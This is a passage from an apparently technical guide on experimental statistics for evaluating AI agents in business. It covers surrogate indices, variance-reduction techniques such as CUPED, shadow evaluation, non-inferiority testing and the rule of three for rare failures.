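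The standard error of the six-quarter estimate was 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the nine-year result. Predictions vary less than real outcomes because they leave out the part of each person's outcome that the surrogates cannot explain. But the smaller standard error reflects only chance variation and is calculated as if the assumptions were true. A direct check rejected comparability here, although the discrepancy was only about 1 point. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data are consistent with any effect between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4.

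### How the predictions fail

Athey and colleagues illustrate a failure of surrogacy with misleading ads. In old data from honest ads, people who click are more likely to buy. An ad designed only to attract clicks raises clicks but not purchases, so the index predicts sales that don't happen. The retailer's formula would similarly overestimate the value of an AI agent that gets customers to order by offering to take anything back, because the returns arrive after the first month.

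Hidden differences between customers are a more common problem. Suppose past customers who ordered in the first month spent $50 more over the year, but $30 of that was because keen cyclists order early and buy a lot anyway. An extra order that the agent causes is then worth $20, so 0.03 extra orders add $0.60 instead of the predicted $1.50. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such confounding can even lead to a predicted gain when the long-run effect is a loss. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a related problem. If the retailer used to send its catalog to customers who ordered early, the $50 includes sales that the catalog produced.

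Predictions can also be too low. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate estimates with the actual results of nine long randomized trials in developing countries. The surrogate estimates were too low by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably partly because the surrogates missed some of the ways the programs worked. A company therefore cannot treat its prediction as a safe lower or upper limit.

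Many workshop participants doubted that the assumptions hold on their own platforms. A surrogate also stops predicting the long-term outcome when a team starts to optimize for it. For example, if activity after 7 days has predicted activity after 60, a team can raise the 7-day figure by sending a notification every 7 days, but that would not produce the 60-day gain. Because an agent keeps running after the test, it can also affect customers in month eight in ways that first-month outcomes don't measure.

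### Netflix's 200 experiments

The largest public check of short-run predictions comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 experiments with 1,098 new versions of the company's recommendation algorithms. It predicts the effect over 63 days from the first 14 days and compares the prediction with the measured effect. The surrogates were the daily values of the outcome itself.

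The two methods reached the same conclusion about 95% of the time, but a rule that declared every result insignificant would have agreed with the 63-day results 79% of the time, because 79% of them were not significant. Zhang and colleagues also asked what would have happened if Netflix had launched every version with a significant gain. Of the versions launched on the 14-day prediction, 79% also showed a significant gain over 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant 63-day gain and none that proved significantly harmful.

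Two-week tests may be worthwhile even though they miss a third of the good versions. Netflix would need to run about 54% more experiments to find as many improvements, and two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many experiments. A small business with one agent to test cannot make up for a missed improvement by running more experiments.

Two features of the study make the agreement look stronger than it would be for an AI agent. The first 14 days are part of the 63, so a chance gain in those days raises both figures. Netflix had also run many similar experiments on the same kind of algorithm. Sigerson and colleagues report a broad consensus that a surrogate works well only for the class of experiment that produced it, so a formula from tests of notifications may be inaccurate for tests of ranking.

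For a familiar kind of change, elaborate formulas for predicting long-run effects may add little. Workshop participants found it hard to beat predictions based on the short-run effect on the outcome itself. Revenue can be an exception. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers should receive an offer, and found that choosing by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. After the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates of the offer's effect that were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

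### Agents that change during the test

A company that runs a long test or holdout assumes that it will still be using what it tested. That is doubtful with AI agents, because vendors replace models within months. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's recent measurements suggest, it will grow about tenfold during a one-year test. Cursor, for example, added its agent features partway through the period that He and colleagues studied, and made them the default in February 2025. They found similar results for projects that adopted Cursor before and after those changes, but today's agents are far more capable than any in the study.

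People also find new uses for an agent. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a roundtable of researchers from technology companies and universities, gives the example of a coding agent. A two-week experiment might cover mostly routine debugging, but after the launch developers might use the agent for migrations, which move a program to a new language or system.

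If the mix of tasks changes after launch but the saving on each kind of task stays the same, the company can reweight its results. Suppose the agent saves 20 minutes on a debugging task and 5 minutes on writing a test. If 70% of the tasks in the experiment are debugging and 30% are writing tests, the average saving is 15.5 minutes. If the mix after launch is 40% debugging and 60% writing tests, the average falls to 11 minutes.

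Reweighting cannot estimate the agent's effect on tasks that were not in the experiment. Suppose that after launch, half of the work is migrations, 35% is debugging and 15% is tests. Debugging and tests contribute a saving of 7.75 minutes to the average. If the agent saves 30 minutes per migration, the average is a saving of 22.75 minutes, but if it adds 30 minutes, the average is a loss of 7.25 minutes. Running more debugging tasks in the experiment would not narrow that range.

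Chou and colleagues disagree about whether AI products need new methods of evaluation. They discuss several existing ones that could help:

- In a shadow evaluation, the company runs a new version on the same live requests as the current one but shows users only the current version's answers. This quickly compares the quality and cost of two versions, including on new kinds of task. It does not show how customers would have reacted to the new answers, so it cannot measure sales or learning.
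- In a controlled rollout, a small random group gets the new version first. The company can see real reactions and stop if something goes wrong, but a small group can reveal only large effects.
- A long-term holdout compares having no agent with having whatever agent the company currently uses. It cannot show which upgrade produced the gain.

The holdout remains useful even though the agent keeps changing, because small gains add up. Suppose a company upgrades its sales agent four times in a year and each upgrade adds 1% to sales. With a coefficient of variation of 10, detecting one upgrade takes nearly 16 million customers per group. Detecting the combined 4% after the last upgrade takes about 980,000 per group. A company with a few million customers can learn whether its agents as a whole raise sales, but would have to choose between versions mostly by shadow evaluation.

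The holdout's estimate for the latest version is still imperfect, because customers remember earlier versions. Chou and colleagues point out that people who have a bad early experience may not come back after the model improves. If an agent drove some customers away in spring, a comparison the following winter counts those lost sales against a newer agent that might have kept those customers.

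## Techniques that reduce noise

Much of the variation in an outcome exists before a test begins, because some workers are slow, some claims are long and some customers always spend a lot. Variance reduction removes this variation from the estimate, so a company that cannot add customers or weeks to a test can still get a more precise result. The sample a test needs is proportional to the variance, so halving the variance halves the number of tasks, workers or customers required.

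### CUPED

*Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced CUPED, which was developed for experiments at Bing and is now the standard technique for reducing noise in online tests. CUPED subtracts from each unit's outcome the part that the unit's behavior before the experiment predicts.

Let *Y* be a unit's outcome during the test and *X* a covariate, which is information about the unit from before the test that helps to predict *Y*. The usual covariate is the same outcome in an earlier period. The company replaces *Y* with

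*Y*′ = *Y* − θ(*X* − average of *X* over both groups).

The variance of *Y*′ is

σ_Y² − 2θρσ_Xσ_Y + θ²σ_X²,

where ρ is the correlation between *X* and *Y*. This is smallest when θ = ρσ_Y/σ_X, the slope of the line that best predicts *Y* from *X*. With that θ, the variance is

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²).

The variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 cuts the required sample by only 9%, while 0.5 cuts it by 25%, 0.7 by 49% and 0.9 by 81%.

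Suppose the bicycle retailer gives its support agent to 10 of its 20 workers, each of whom handles 20 claims in the month of the test. Lasting differences in speed between workers give their monthly averages a variance of 90, and differences between claims add 810/20, or 40.5, for a total of 130.5. Only the lasting differences carry over from one month to the next, so the correlation between a worker's averages in two months is 90/130.5, or 0.69. θ is also 0.69, because the averages have the same variance in both months.

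| Average minutes per claim | Workers without the agent | Workers with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Month before the test | 40 | 43 |
| Month of the test | 40 | 24 |

The unadjusted comparison shows a saving of 16 minutes. But the workers who got the agent happened to be 3 minutes slower beforehand, and about 2 minutes of that gap (0.69 × 3) would have carried over into the test. Adjusting for this raises the estimated saving to 18 minutes and cuts the standard error from 5.1 minutes to 3.7. With a year of past claims as the covariate, the correlation rises to 0.82 and the standard error falls to 3.0 minutes, which is what 400 independent claims would give. The retailer thus recovers almost all the precision it lost by assigning the agent to whole workers.

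The gain depends on how steady the outcome is. At Bing, Deng and colleagues cut the variance by about half. Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* measures the gain with an "effective traffic multiplier", 1/(1 − ρ²), which is how many times as many users a plain comparison would need for the same precision. In week-long tests on one part of a Microsoft product, the multiplier was 1.05 or less for more than two-thirds of the outcomes. On another part of the same product, it was above 1.2 for more than half of the outcomes.

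Purchases are among the harder outcomes to predict. In *When Less Is More*, adjusting for demographics and past purchases improved precision by 5%, which implies that they explained only about 9% of the variation in sales. A company can use its own records to calculate how closely such data correlate with sales before it builds anything. The adjustment doesn't help with first-time visitors, because the company has no past data on them.

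### Why the covariate must come from before the test

CUPED does not bias the result as long as the agent cannot have changed the covariate. The covariate's average then differs between the two groups only by chance, so the correction is zero on average.

Suppose the retailer adjusts instead for the minutes each worker spends looking up orders during the test. Looking up an order takes 10 minutes by hand and 1 minute with the agent, so the agent creates a 9-minute gap in the covariate. With θ = 1, the adjustment subtracts those 9 minutes from the 18-minute saving, leaving an estimate of 9 minutes. In general, the bias is θ times the agent's effect on the covariate, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

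An analyst who needs pre-test data can easily use data from the test period by accident. For example, a customer database may overwrite "orders in the last 90 days" every night, so the figure at the end of the test includes the agent's own sales. Saving a copy of the records before the test starts avoids the problem.

### Many covariates and machine learning

A company usually knows more about a worker or customer than one earlier result, so it can put several covariates in a regression, as METR did with developers' forecasts in its early-2025 trial. The variance then falls by a fraction R², the share of the variation that the covariates explain together. With one covariate, R² is ρ² and the regression gives essentially the CUPED estimate.

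Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments*, went further at Facebook by training a model to predict each user's outcome from data collected before the test. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the users at random into two halves.
2. Train a model on each half and use it to predict the outcomes of the other half.
3. Run a regression of the outcome on the treatment, with the prediction as a covariate.

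Cross-fitting means predicting only for users the model was not trained on. Without it, a flexible model could reproduce a user's outcome almost exactly, including any part the treatment caused, and the adjustment would subtract most of the effect. The regression in the third step protects against a bad model. If the predictions are useless, their slope comes out near zero, and in a large sample the estimate is no noisier than a plain comparison.

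Guo and colleagues tested the method on 48 outcomes that Facebook monitors, with about 400,000 users for each. They split the users into two groups, treated both the same, and used data from the three weeks before the test to predict outcomes in the following week. The variance was 72% to 74% lower than in a plain comparison and 19% lower than when adjusting only for the outcome's own past value. A plain comparison would have needed 5.4 times as many users on average to match this precision. The regression guarantees only that the result is no noisier than a plain comparison, and for one outcome the method was much noisier than adjusting for the past value alone.

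Most companies should expect a smaller reduction in variance than Facebook, which has rich data on people who open its apps constantly. In eight large social science experiments, covariates reduced the variance by a median of about 25%. In 50 medical trials, the median reduction was 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no outcomes, and machine learning did no better than ordinary regression.

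### Predictions written by AI models

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model can supply a useful covariate. The model predicts each person's outcome from what the company knew about them before the test, and the analyst includes that prediction in an ordinary regression. If the model has not seen any outcomes from the test, its prediction can be used like any other covariate recorded beforehand, without cross-fitting.

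They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in three applications:

- Two survey experiments on how the wording of a choice affects it, one about organ donation and one about green energy. The model read each participant's answers to 500 earlier questions.
- A marketing email, where the outcome was whether the customer visited the website. The model read eight facts about each customer.
- A new search ranking on a consumer platform, where the outcome was the number of successful conversions. The model read each user's earlier activity.

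| Experiment | People | Reduction in variance from AI predictions | From other data | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | 600 | 2% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Green energy | 600 | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Marketing email | 42,613 | 1.1% | 2.9% | not reported |
| Search ranking | 5,000 | 1.3% | 15.5% | 16.4% |

The gains are small where the company already has good numerical records. For the search ranking, the user's number of past conversions was far more useful than the AI prediction. A better model would help only up to a point, because some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. In simulations, Arbour and colleagues found that even the best possible predictions helped little when the outcome depended mostly on chance. They still recommend the method, because it takes few resources and the regression makes it nearly harmless.

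That safety depends on the regression. Some forms of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine many AI predictions with a smaller number of real measurements, subtract the whole prediction instead of estimating how much of it to subtract. This amounts to fixing θ at 1. If the predictions vary as much as the outcomes, the variance becomes

2(1 − ρ)σ_Y².

Subtracting the whole prediction from the outcome lowers the variance only if the correlation between the two is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, it raises the variance by 40%, while regression would lower it by 9%. It raised the variance by 36% in the organ donation experiment, where the correlation was 0.13, and by 8% in the green energy experiment, where it was 0.37. Versions that estimate θ, the multiple of the prediction to subtract, from the data avoid this problem and are equivalent to regression.

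Replacing missing human answers with AI ones is much riskier. Arbour and colleagues used a model to guess what each participant would have done under the other wording. With those guesses included, the estimated effect for green energy was a fall of 20 percentage points, whereas a plain comparison of the real participants showed a rise of 25 points. The standard error was slightly smaller with the guesses, so the wrong estimate also looked more precise.

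Other tests of simulated people have both underestimated and overestimated effects. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found that a language model's raw responses to headlines recovered 39% of the effect on human readers. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past marketing tests and found that an off-the-shelf model systematically overestimated the effects. In both studies, calibrating the model against human data removed much of the error, but a company with a new agent has little human data for this.

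When a company uses AI predictions as covariates, the model must not see any data from after the assignment, such as the transcript of a conversation with the agent. The company should also fix the model and the prompt in advance, because an analyst who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that makes the gain significant is more likely to report a false alarm.

### Pairs and strata

A company can balance differences between tasks when it assigns the agent, instead of correcting for them after the test. Suppose again that half of the retailer's claims are easy and take 20 minutes by hand on average, and half are hard and take 60. Each type's average is 20 minutes from the overall mean of 40, so the difference between types contributes 20², or 400, to the total variance of 900. If the retailer sorts claims into these two strata, assigns the agent to exactly half of each, and compares claims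 within each stratum, it removes 400/900 of the variance and needs 44% fewer claims.

In a paired test, the company matches the most similar tasks or workers in twos, gives the agent to one member of each pair at random, and averages the differences within pairs. If the outcomes within a pair have a correlation of *r*, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated effect by a fraction *r*. Matching closely on a covariate that has a correlation of ρ with the outcome gives *r* = ρ², so pairing on past results reduces variance about as much as CUPED. Running two agents on the same benchmark is an especially close form of pairing.

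Pairing is most useful in small tests, where chance can easily put most of the fast workers in one group. But its drawback is also larger in small tests, because it leaves fewer independent differences from which to estimate the noise. With ten workers in five pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 3.7 standard errors, compared with 3.2 for two separate groups of five. At that size, pairing helps only if the correlation within pairs is above about 0.26.

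To use matched pairs, a company needs a list of tasks or workers to match before the test begins. If one member of a pair drops out, the other's data usually becomes useless. Stratifying handles dropouts better, and it works for claims that arrive one at a time as long as somebody classifies each claim before it is randomly assigned.

### Giving each worker both conditions

A crossover design compares each worker with themselves. Every worker spends one period with the agent and one without it, in random order, so lasting differences in speed between workers don't add noise to the comparison.

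Suppose the retailer's 20 workers each handle 20 claims a month for two months. If 10 of them have the agent throughout and 10 never do, the standard error is 4.7 minutes. If all 20 have it for one month and work by hand for the other, the standard error is 2.0 minutes. The fixed groups would need about 5.4 times as many workers to match the crossover. In general, the variance of the crossover relative to two fixed groups is

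(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between a worker's results in the two periods. Half of the workers should start with the agent, so that a busy season affects both conditions equally.

The crossover design assumes that the agent's effect stops when the company takes it away. If what workers learn from the drafts keeps saving them 4 minutes per claim afterward, the workers who had the agent first show a saving of 14 minutes instead of 18, and the average over both orders is 16. If workers lose skills during the month with the agent, the measured saving is too large. The retailer can discard the first week after each switch, but this removes only effects that fade within a week. Workers must also agree to give the agent up, which many developers in METR's late-2025 trial refused to do.

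A company can show a simulated customer both versions of a marketing campaign without the first affecting the response to the second, because it can restart the customer without any memory. When Hut and Masoero showed both versions to each simulated customer, the standard errors were about 2.4 times smaller. This added precision applies only to the simulation and is not evidence that real customers would behave the same way.

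### Running two agents on the same requests

In a shadow evaluation, two agents handle the same live requests, and each customer sees only one answer. Chou and colleagues point out that this allows a paired comparison. Request difficulty affects both agents, so most of its effect cancels out when their results are compared.

Suppose the current version succeeds on 70% of requests and the new one on 75%. With separate requests for each version, detecting the difference takes about 1,250 per group, or 2,500 in total. Now suppose both versions handle the same requests, and only the new one succeeds on 10% of them, while only the old one succeeds on 5%. The number of requests needed is

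*n* = 2.8² × (0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 460.

The versions get the same result on the other 85% of requests, so those requests add nothing to the difference between them. Reviewers can also skip any request on which both versions made the same decision. If the two versions' successes were unrelated, the versions would disagree on 40% of requests, and the company would need about 1,250 requests.

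Running a hidden second agent on the same requests means the company pays to run two agents and needs a reliable way to judge answers that no customer saw. The hidden agent must work on a copy of the company's systems so that it does not, for example, issue a second refund. In a conversation, only the first replies are strictly comparable, because the customer's next message responds to the answer they received.

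The retailer could make a limited comparison between the agent and no agent. While workers decide claims by hand, the agent would draft decisions on the same claims that the workers don't see, and an auditor would check both. That would show how often the drafts are wrong, but not how many of the wrong drafts a worker would catch.

### Counting only the cases the agent could affect

Customers the agent could not have affected add noise to a test but no effect. In the Yahoo! experiment, dropping such data saved 43% of the sample.

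Suppose the retailer's accessories agent offers a conversation only to visitors who stay on a product page for a minute, which a fifth of visitors do. Its average effect of 12 cents per visitor is then 60 cents per qualifying visitor and nothing for the rest. If qualifying visitors' spending has a standard deviation of $60, compared with $40 for all visitors, a test that compares only qualifying visitors needs 157,000 of them per group, which takes 785,000 visitors per group. Comparing all visitors takes 1.7 million per group. Excluding visitors who don't qualify reduces the required sample by 55%, which is the share of the total variance that comes from them.

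The retailer must compare visitors who chatted with the agent to the same kind of visitor in the control group, because comparing them to all control visitors would bring back selection bias. Yahoo! solved this problem by showing the control group an unrelated ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why this fails on modern platforms, which learn whom to show each ad. A platform shows an ad for expensive shoes to people who like fashion and an ad for rescuing sea turtles to people who like nature, so the two audiences differ even before seeing the ads.

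In the ghost ads method, the platform runs the auction for each ad space as if the real ad were taking part, records when it would have won, and shows the control group whichever other ad won. The record is the "ghost ad", which the user never sees. Platforms that cannot be sure an ad will appear can run the same simulated auction for both groups and compare the people it predicted would see the ad. In a campaign for an online sports retailer, 99.9% of the treatment-group users whom the simulation flagged saw the ad. The simulation missed 3.2% of the people who saw the ad, but they accounted for only 0.2% of the ads shown.

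A log of the conversations an agent would have offered also reduces noise, as long as the same rule produces it in both groups. The rule must not depend on anything the agent has already done. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of a new contacts page at LinkedIn in which a faulty eligibility check dropped users from the experiment once they had seen the new page, so they appeared to have left the site after one visit. Using only each customer's first qualifying moment is safest, because the agent may change how often later ones occur.

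Restricting the analysis also removes any effect the agent has elsewhere, such as the higher ratings on chats that Alibaba's agent never touched.

### Capping extreme values

A few very large orders can produce most of the variance in sales. Capping reduces this variance by replacing every value above a limit with the limit itself. Kohavi and colleagues report that capping Bing's revenue at $10 per user per week made it possible to detect a 30% smaller change with the same number of users. Detecting a given change therefore took about half as many users.

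Capping also makes the usual confidence intervals more reliable in smaller tests. The standard formulas assume that the average follows a bell curve, which takes more users when the outcome is skewed, meaning that it has a long tail of high values. Kohavi and colleagues recommend at least 355*s*² users per group, where *s* is the skewness. For Bing's revenue per user, that is about 114,000 users before capping and about 10,000 after. The rule is largely unnecessary when the groups are the same size, because the skew cancels out in the difference between their averages.

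A capped test measures the effect on capped sales, which can differ from the effect on the company's income. This matters more for agents than for small changes to a web page, because an agent can make rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose the support agent's draft leads the retailer to pay a fraudster $30,000 once in every 10,000 claims. That costs $3 per claim and turns the agent's $1.50 gain into a $1.50 loss. With losses capped at $1,000, the fraud costs only 10 cents per claim and the agent appears to add $1.40. The retailer should choose the cap from past data before the test, apply it to both groups, and review every value above it separately.

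Giving less weight to people whose behavior varies a lot can reduce noise. Facebook's *Increasing the sensitivity of A/B tests by utilizing the variance estimates* (2020) describes ranking users by how much their behavior varied before the test and dividing them into strata. This cut the variance by 17% with less than 2% bias, and by close to 50% when combined with CUPED. The bias would be larger for an agent that mainly helps irregular customers, such as those who place one big order a year.

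### Replacing revenue with a less noisy outcome

Counting buyers instead of dollars, as in the test of phone messages, removes the variation in how much buyers spend. If a small share *p* of visitors buy, the squared coefficient of variation of the outcome per visitor falls from about (1 + *b*²)/*p* to about 1/*p*, where *b* is the coefficient of variation of spending among buyers. If the agent raises the number of buyers and total spending by the same percentage, counting buyers reduces the required sample by half when *b* is 1 and by 80% when *b* is 2.

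Johnson and colleagues compared dollars with two less noisy outcomes in the sports retailer's campaign:

| Outcome | Increase | Distance from zero, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the website | 26.6% | 40 |
| Transactions | 12.0% | 5.4 |
| Sales in dollars | 10.8% | 3.5 |

With about 1/137 of the users, the effect on visitors would have been as clear as the effect on sales was with all of them. But in percentage terms, visitors rose 2.5 times as much as sales.

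A substitute metric can move in the wrong direction. Suppose the accessories agent closes more sales by offering a 20% discount. If 10% more visitors buy, the number of buyers rises, but revenue per visitor falls by 12%, since 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. A substitute can also miss most of the benefit, as a count of online purchases would have in the Yahoo! experiment, where the clothing retailer made over 80% of its added sales in physical stores. A surrogate index reduces this problem by combining several early outcomes.

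### Tasks with no history

An agent often takes on work the company has never done, so there are no earlier results to use as a covariate, but a forecast can be used instead. Suppose the retailer starts repairing bicycles by mail and wants to test an agent that plans each repair. Before random assignment, a worker reads the customer's request and estimates how many minutes the planning would take by hand.

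If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the actual times, they reduce the required sample by 49%. With the same noise as warranty claims, detecting a 10% saving would take about 460 requests per group instead of 900. At 100 requests a week, the test would last 9 weeks instead of 18, and forecasting would take a worker about a minute per request. The forecasts help as long as workers give longer ones to longer tasks, even if they are inaccurate on average. For example, if a worker always guesses half of the true time, θ doubles and the precision stays the same.

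The forecast has to come before the assignment. If a worker already knows that the agent will help and forecasts 10 minutes less for those requests, the adjustment with θ = 0.7 removes 7 minutes from the measured saving.

An AI model can make the forecasts too. The results of Arbour and colleagues suggest that it will help most when the information is in text or images, such as the customer's description of a grinding noise, and no numerical records already predict the outcome. When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the repair plan is correct, the model should give a probability instead of a yes-or-no prediction. One way to get a probability is to average 10 to 20 answers from the model.

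The company can improve the forecasts while the test runs, provided it uses only earlier results to adjust later ones. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes new covariates for an experiment. The system fixes the covariates and the formulas that use them before each batch's outcomes become available, then adjusts those outcomes. The model uses the new outcomes to identify which covariates were useful and proposes better ones for the next batch. The estimate stays unbiased even if the formulas are wrong, because none of them depends on the outcomes it adjusts.

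Some of the other techniques also work without past data. The retailer can sort repair requests into strata by forecast, give each worker both conditions in turn, or run two planning agents on the same requests. Capping is harder without past data because the retailer doesn't know which values are extreme.

### Combining techniques

The savings from these techniques multiply only when each removes different noise. In the search ranking experiment, users' past conversions and the AI prediction drew on the same activity, so the prediction added less than one percentage point. Restricting the analysis, counting buyers and adjusting for past purchases overlap less. For the accessories agent, the restriction lowers the requirement from 1.7 million visitors per group to 785,000. Counting buyers, with *b* = 1, lowers it to about 390,000, and adjusting for past purchases, with a correlation of 0.3,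 lowers it to about 360,000. Together they cut the requirement by nearly 80%, but a shop with 20,000 visitors per group would still need 18 times as many.

| Technique | Typical saving in sample size | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPED | About 50% at Bing, 10% or less for many purchases | Earlier results for the same units | Bias if the agent can change the covariate |
| Machine-learning predictions | 72–74% at Facebook, usually far less | Many records from before the test, and cross-fitting | Overfitting that hides the effect |
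| AI-written predictions | 1–14% alone | Text or other detail about each unit | Information from after the assignment reaching the model |
| Forecasts for new tasks | 49% at a correlation of 0.7 | An estimate for each task before assignment | Forecasts by someone who knows the assignment |
| Pairs and strata | 44% in the claims example | A way to classify units before assignment | Lost pairs, and little data on the noise in small tests |
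| Both conditions for each worker | About 80% in the claims example | An effect that ends when the agent is gone | Learning or lost skill that carries over |
| Two agents on the same requests | About 80% when the agents usually agree | A reliable judge and a copy of the company's systems | No information on how customers react |
| Only cases the agent could affect | 43% at Yahoo!, 55% for the accessories agent | The same log of qualifying cases in both groups | Missing effects on other cases |
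| Capping | About 50% at Bing | A limit chosen from past data | Hiding rare large gains or losses |
| Weighting by past variability | 17% at Facebook | Past data on each unit's variability | Bias if the agent mainly affects irregular customers |
| Counting buyers instead of dollars | 50–80% | A similar effect on buyers and revenue | Missing a fall in spending per buyer |

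## Detecting harm and ruling it out

Variance reduction makes common outcomes, such as minutes and sales, less noisy. It does little for rare failures, because hardly any information a company has beforehand predicts which task will go badly wrong. The sample size needed also depends on whether the company wants to know if the agent is worse on average, if it causes rare but serious failures, or if any harm stays below a stated size. The table gives the number of claims the bicycle retailer would need to answer such questions about its support agent. All the figures except the last are for 80% power.

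| Question about the support agent | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| Does it add 3 errors per 100 claims? | 1,060 per group |
| Does it add fewer than 3.75 errors per 100, if it truly adds none? | 530 per group |
| Does it add fewer than 3.75 errors per 100, if it truly adds 3? | 16,900 per group |
| Does it double a failure that happens once in 1,000 claims? | 23,500 per group |
| Does it make a $30,000 mistake less than once in 20,000 claims? | 60,000 with the agent and no such mistake |

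### The non-inferiority test

Failing to find a significant increase in errors does not show that an agent is harmless. A company can instead run a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the agent is worse than the alternative by at least a fixed margin. The company then needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. It usually calculates the 95% confidence interval for the difference and checks that the worse end lies inside the margin.

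The retailer can set the margin at 3.75 extra errors per 100 claims, the point where the agent stops paying for itself. In its test of 400 claims, the interval extended to 7.8 extra errors per 100, so the test did not rule out a loss.

If the error rate is *p*₁ without the agent and *p*₂ with it, the number of claims per group is

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*M* − *d*)²,

where *M* is the margin and *d* is the true increase, *p*₂ − *p*₁. This is the formula for telling two rates apart, except that the distance from the true effect to the margin replaces its distance to zero. If the agent adds nothing to the workers' 5% error rate, a margin of 3.75 points requires 7.84 × 0.095 / 0.0375², or about 530 claims per group.

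| Margin, in extra errors per 100 claims | Agent truly adds 0 | Agent truly adds 1 | Agent truly adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,400 per group | cannot pass reliably | cannot pass reliably |
| 2 | 1,900 | 8,100 | cannot pass reliably |
| 3.75 | 530 | 1,100 | 16,900 |
| 5 | 300 | 510 | 2,400 |

The retailer's agent truly adds 3 errors per 100 claims, only 0.75 below the margin of 3.75. At 100 claims a week, showing that it stays within the margin would take six and a half years. A margin of 5 would cut this to less than a year, but an agent that adds 5 errors per 100 loses $2.50 per claim, so passing the test would no longer show that the agent is worth having. A company should therefore set the margin before it sees any results, based on the money at stake.

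An agent can make significantly more errors than the workers and still pass the test. If the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5 extra errors per 100, the agent almost certainly causes extra errors, but too few to outweigh the time it saves.

In a non-inferiority test, sloppy execution makes a harmful agent look safer than it is. Suppose the agent adds 5 errors per 100 claims, and workers secretly use it on 30% of the control claims. The measured increase is then 3.5 per 100, which is inside the margin. In a test for a benefit, the same leak would make the company underestimate the agent.

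Small losses can also add up over successive versions. If a new version passes whenever it adds less than 1 error per 100 to the previous version's rate, five upgrades can add nearly 5 errors per 100 without any version failing its test. Comparing every version with the original control group prevents this.

The margin must also apply to the average over the cases the agent can affect. At Alibaba, customers' average rating over all chats would have passed almost any margin, although ratings fell by 0.41 points in the chats the agent was eligible to take. Whatever its margin, a two-week test also misses harms that build up over months, such as the growing complexity of code written with Cursor.

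### The rule of three

A company often has a clean record and wants to know how much it proves. If each task fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

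For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n claims with no failures is about 3/n. The rate could therefore still be as high as 1.5% after 200 such claims and 0.1% after 3,000.

Lijo uses this rule to work out when a worker may stop checking an AI's drafts. In one example, an undetected error takes up 600 minutes later and a detected one takes 10 minutes to repair, so finding an error saves 590 minutes. If a draft contains an error, the worker needs 5 minutes on average to find it, so the first minute of checking has about a one in five chance of spotting it. With an error rate of *q*, that minute saves about *q* × 590/5, or 118*q* minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if this saving exceeds one minute, so the error rate must be above 1/118, or 0.85%.

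To show that the rate is below 0.85%, the worker needs 352 drafts without an error (roughly 3/0.0085). The drafts must all be for the same kind of task, and the worker has to check each one thoroughly. If the checks catch only 90% of errors, 352 drafts with no errors found show that the rate is below about 0.94%.

Models with acceptable error rates often fail this test. A model with an error rate of 0.5%, which is below the threshold, gets through 352 drafts without an error only 17% of the time. At 0.1% it passes 70% of the time, and to pass 80% of the time it needs an error rate of 0.06%, about one-thirteenth of the threshold. A company can make such failures less common by deciding in advance to allow one error, which raises the number of drafts needed to about 560. A model with an error rate of 0.1% then passes 89% of the time.

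Restarting the count after each error invalidates the test. A model whose error rate is exactly 0.85% will produce 352 clean drafts in a row after about 2,200 drafts on average, so a company could certify it just by testing for long enough. A new model version is a good reason to restart, though, because the old record is from a different system.

### Detecting a doubling of rare failures

Agents that replace people usually have to be compared with people who also fail now and then. Suppose a serious failure happens once in 1,000 tasks without the agent and twice in 1,000 with it. Detecting this takes

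*n* = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 tasks per group.

The retailer would need nine years. If the agent is really no worse than the workers, ruling out a doubling is somewhat easier and takes about 15,700 tasks per group.

For rare failures, power depends almost entirely on the number of failures in the test. The 23,500 tasks in each group would produce about 24 failures without the agent and 47 with it. Detecting a doubling takes about 70 failures in total whether they happen once in a thousand tasks or once in a million, so a test for failures that are ten times rarer needs ten times as many tasks.

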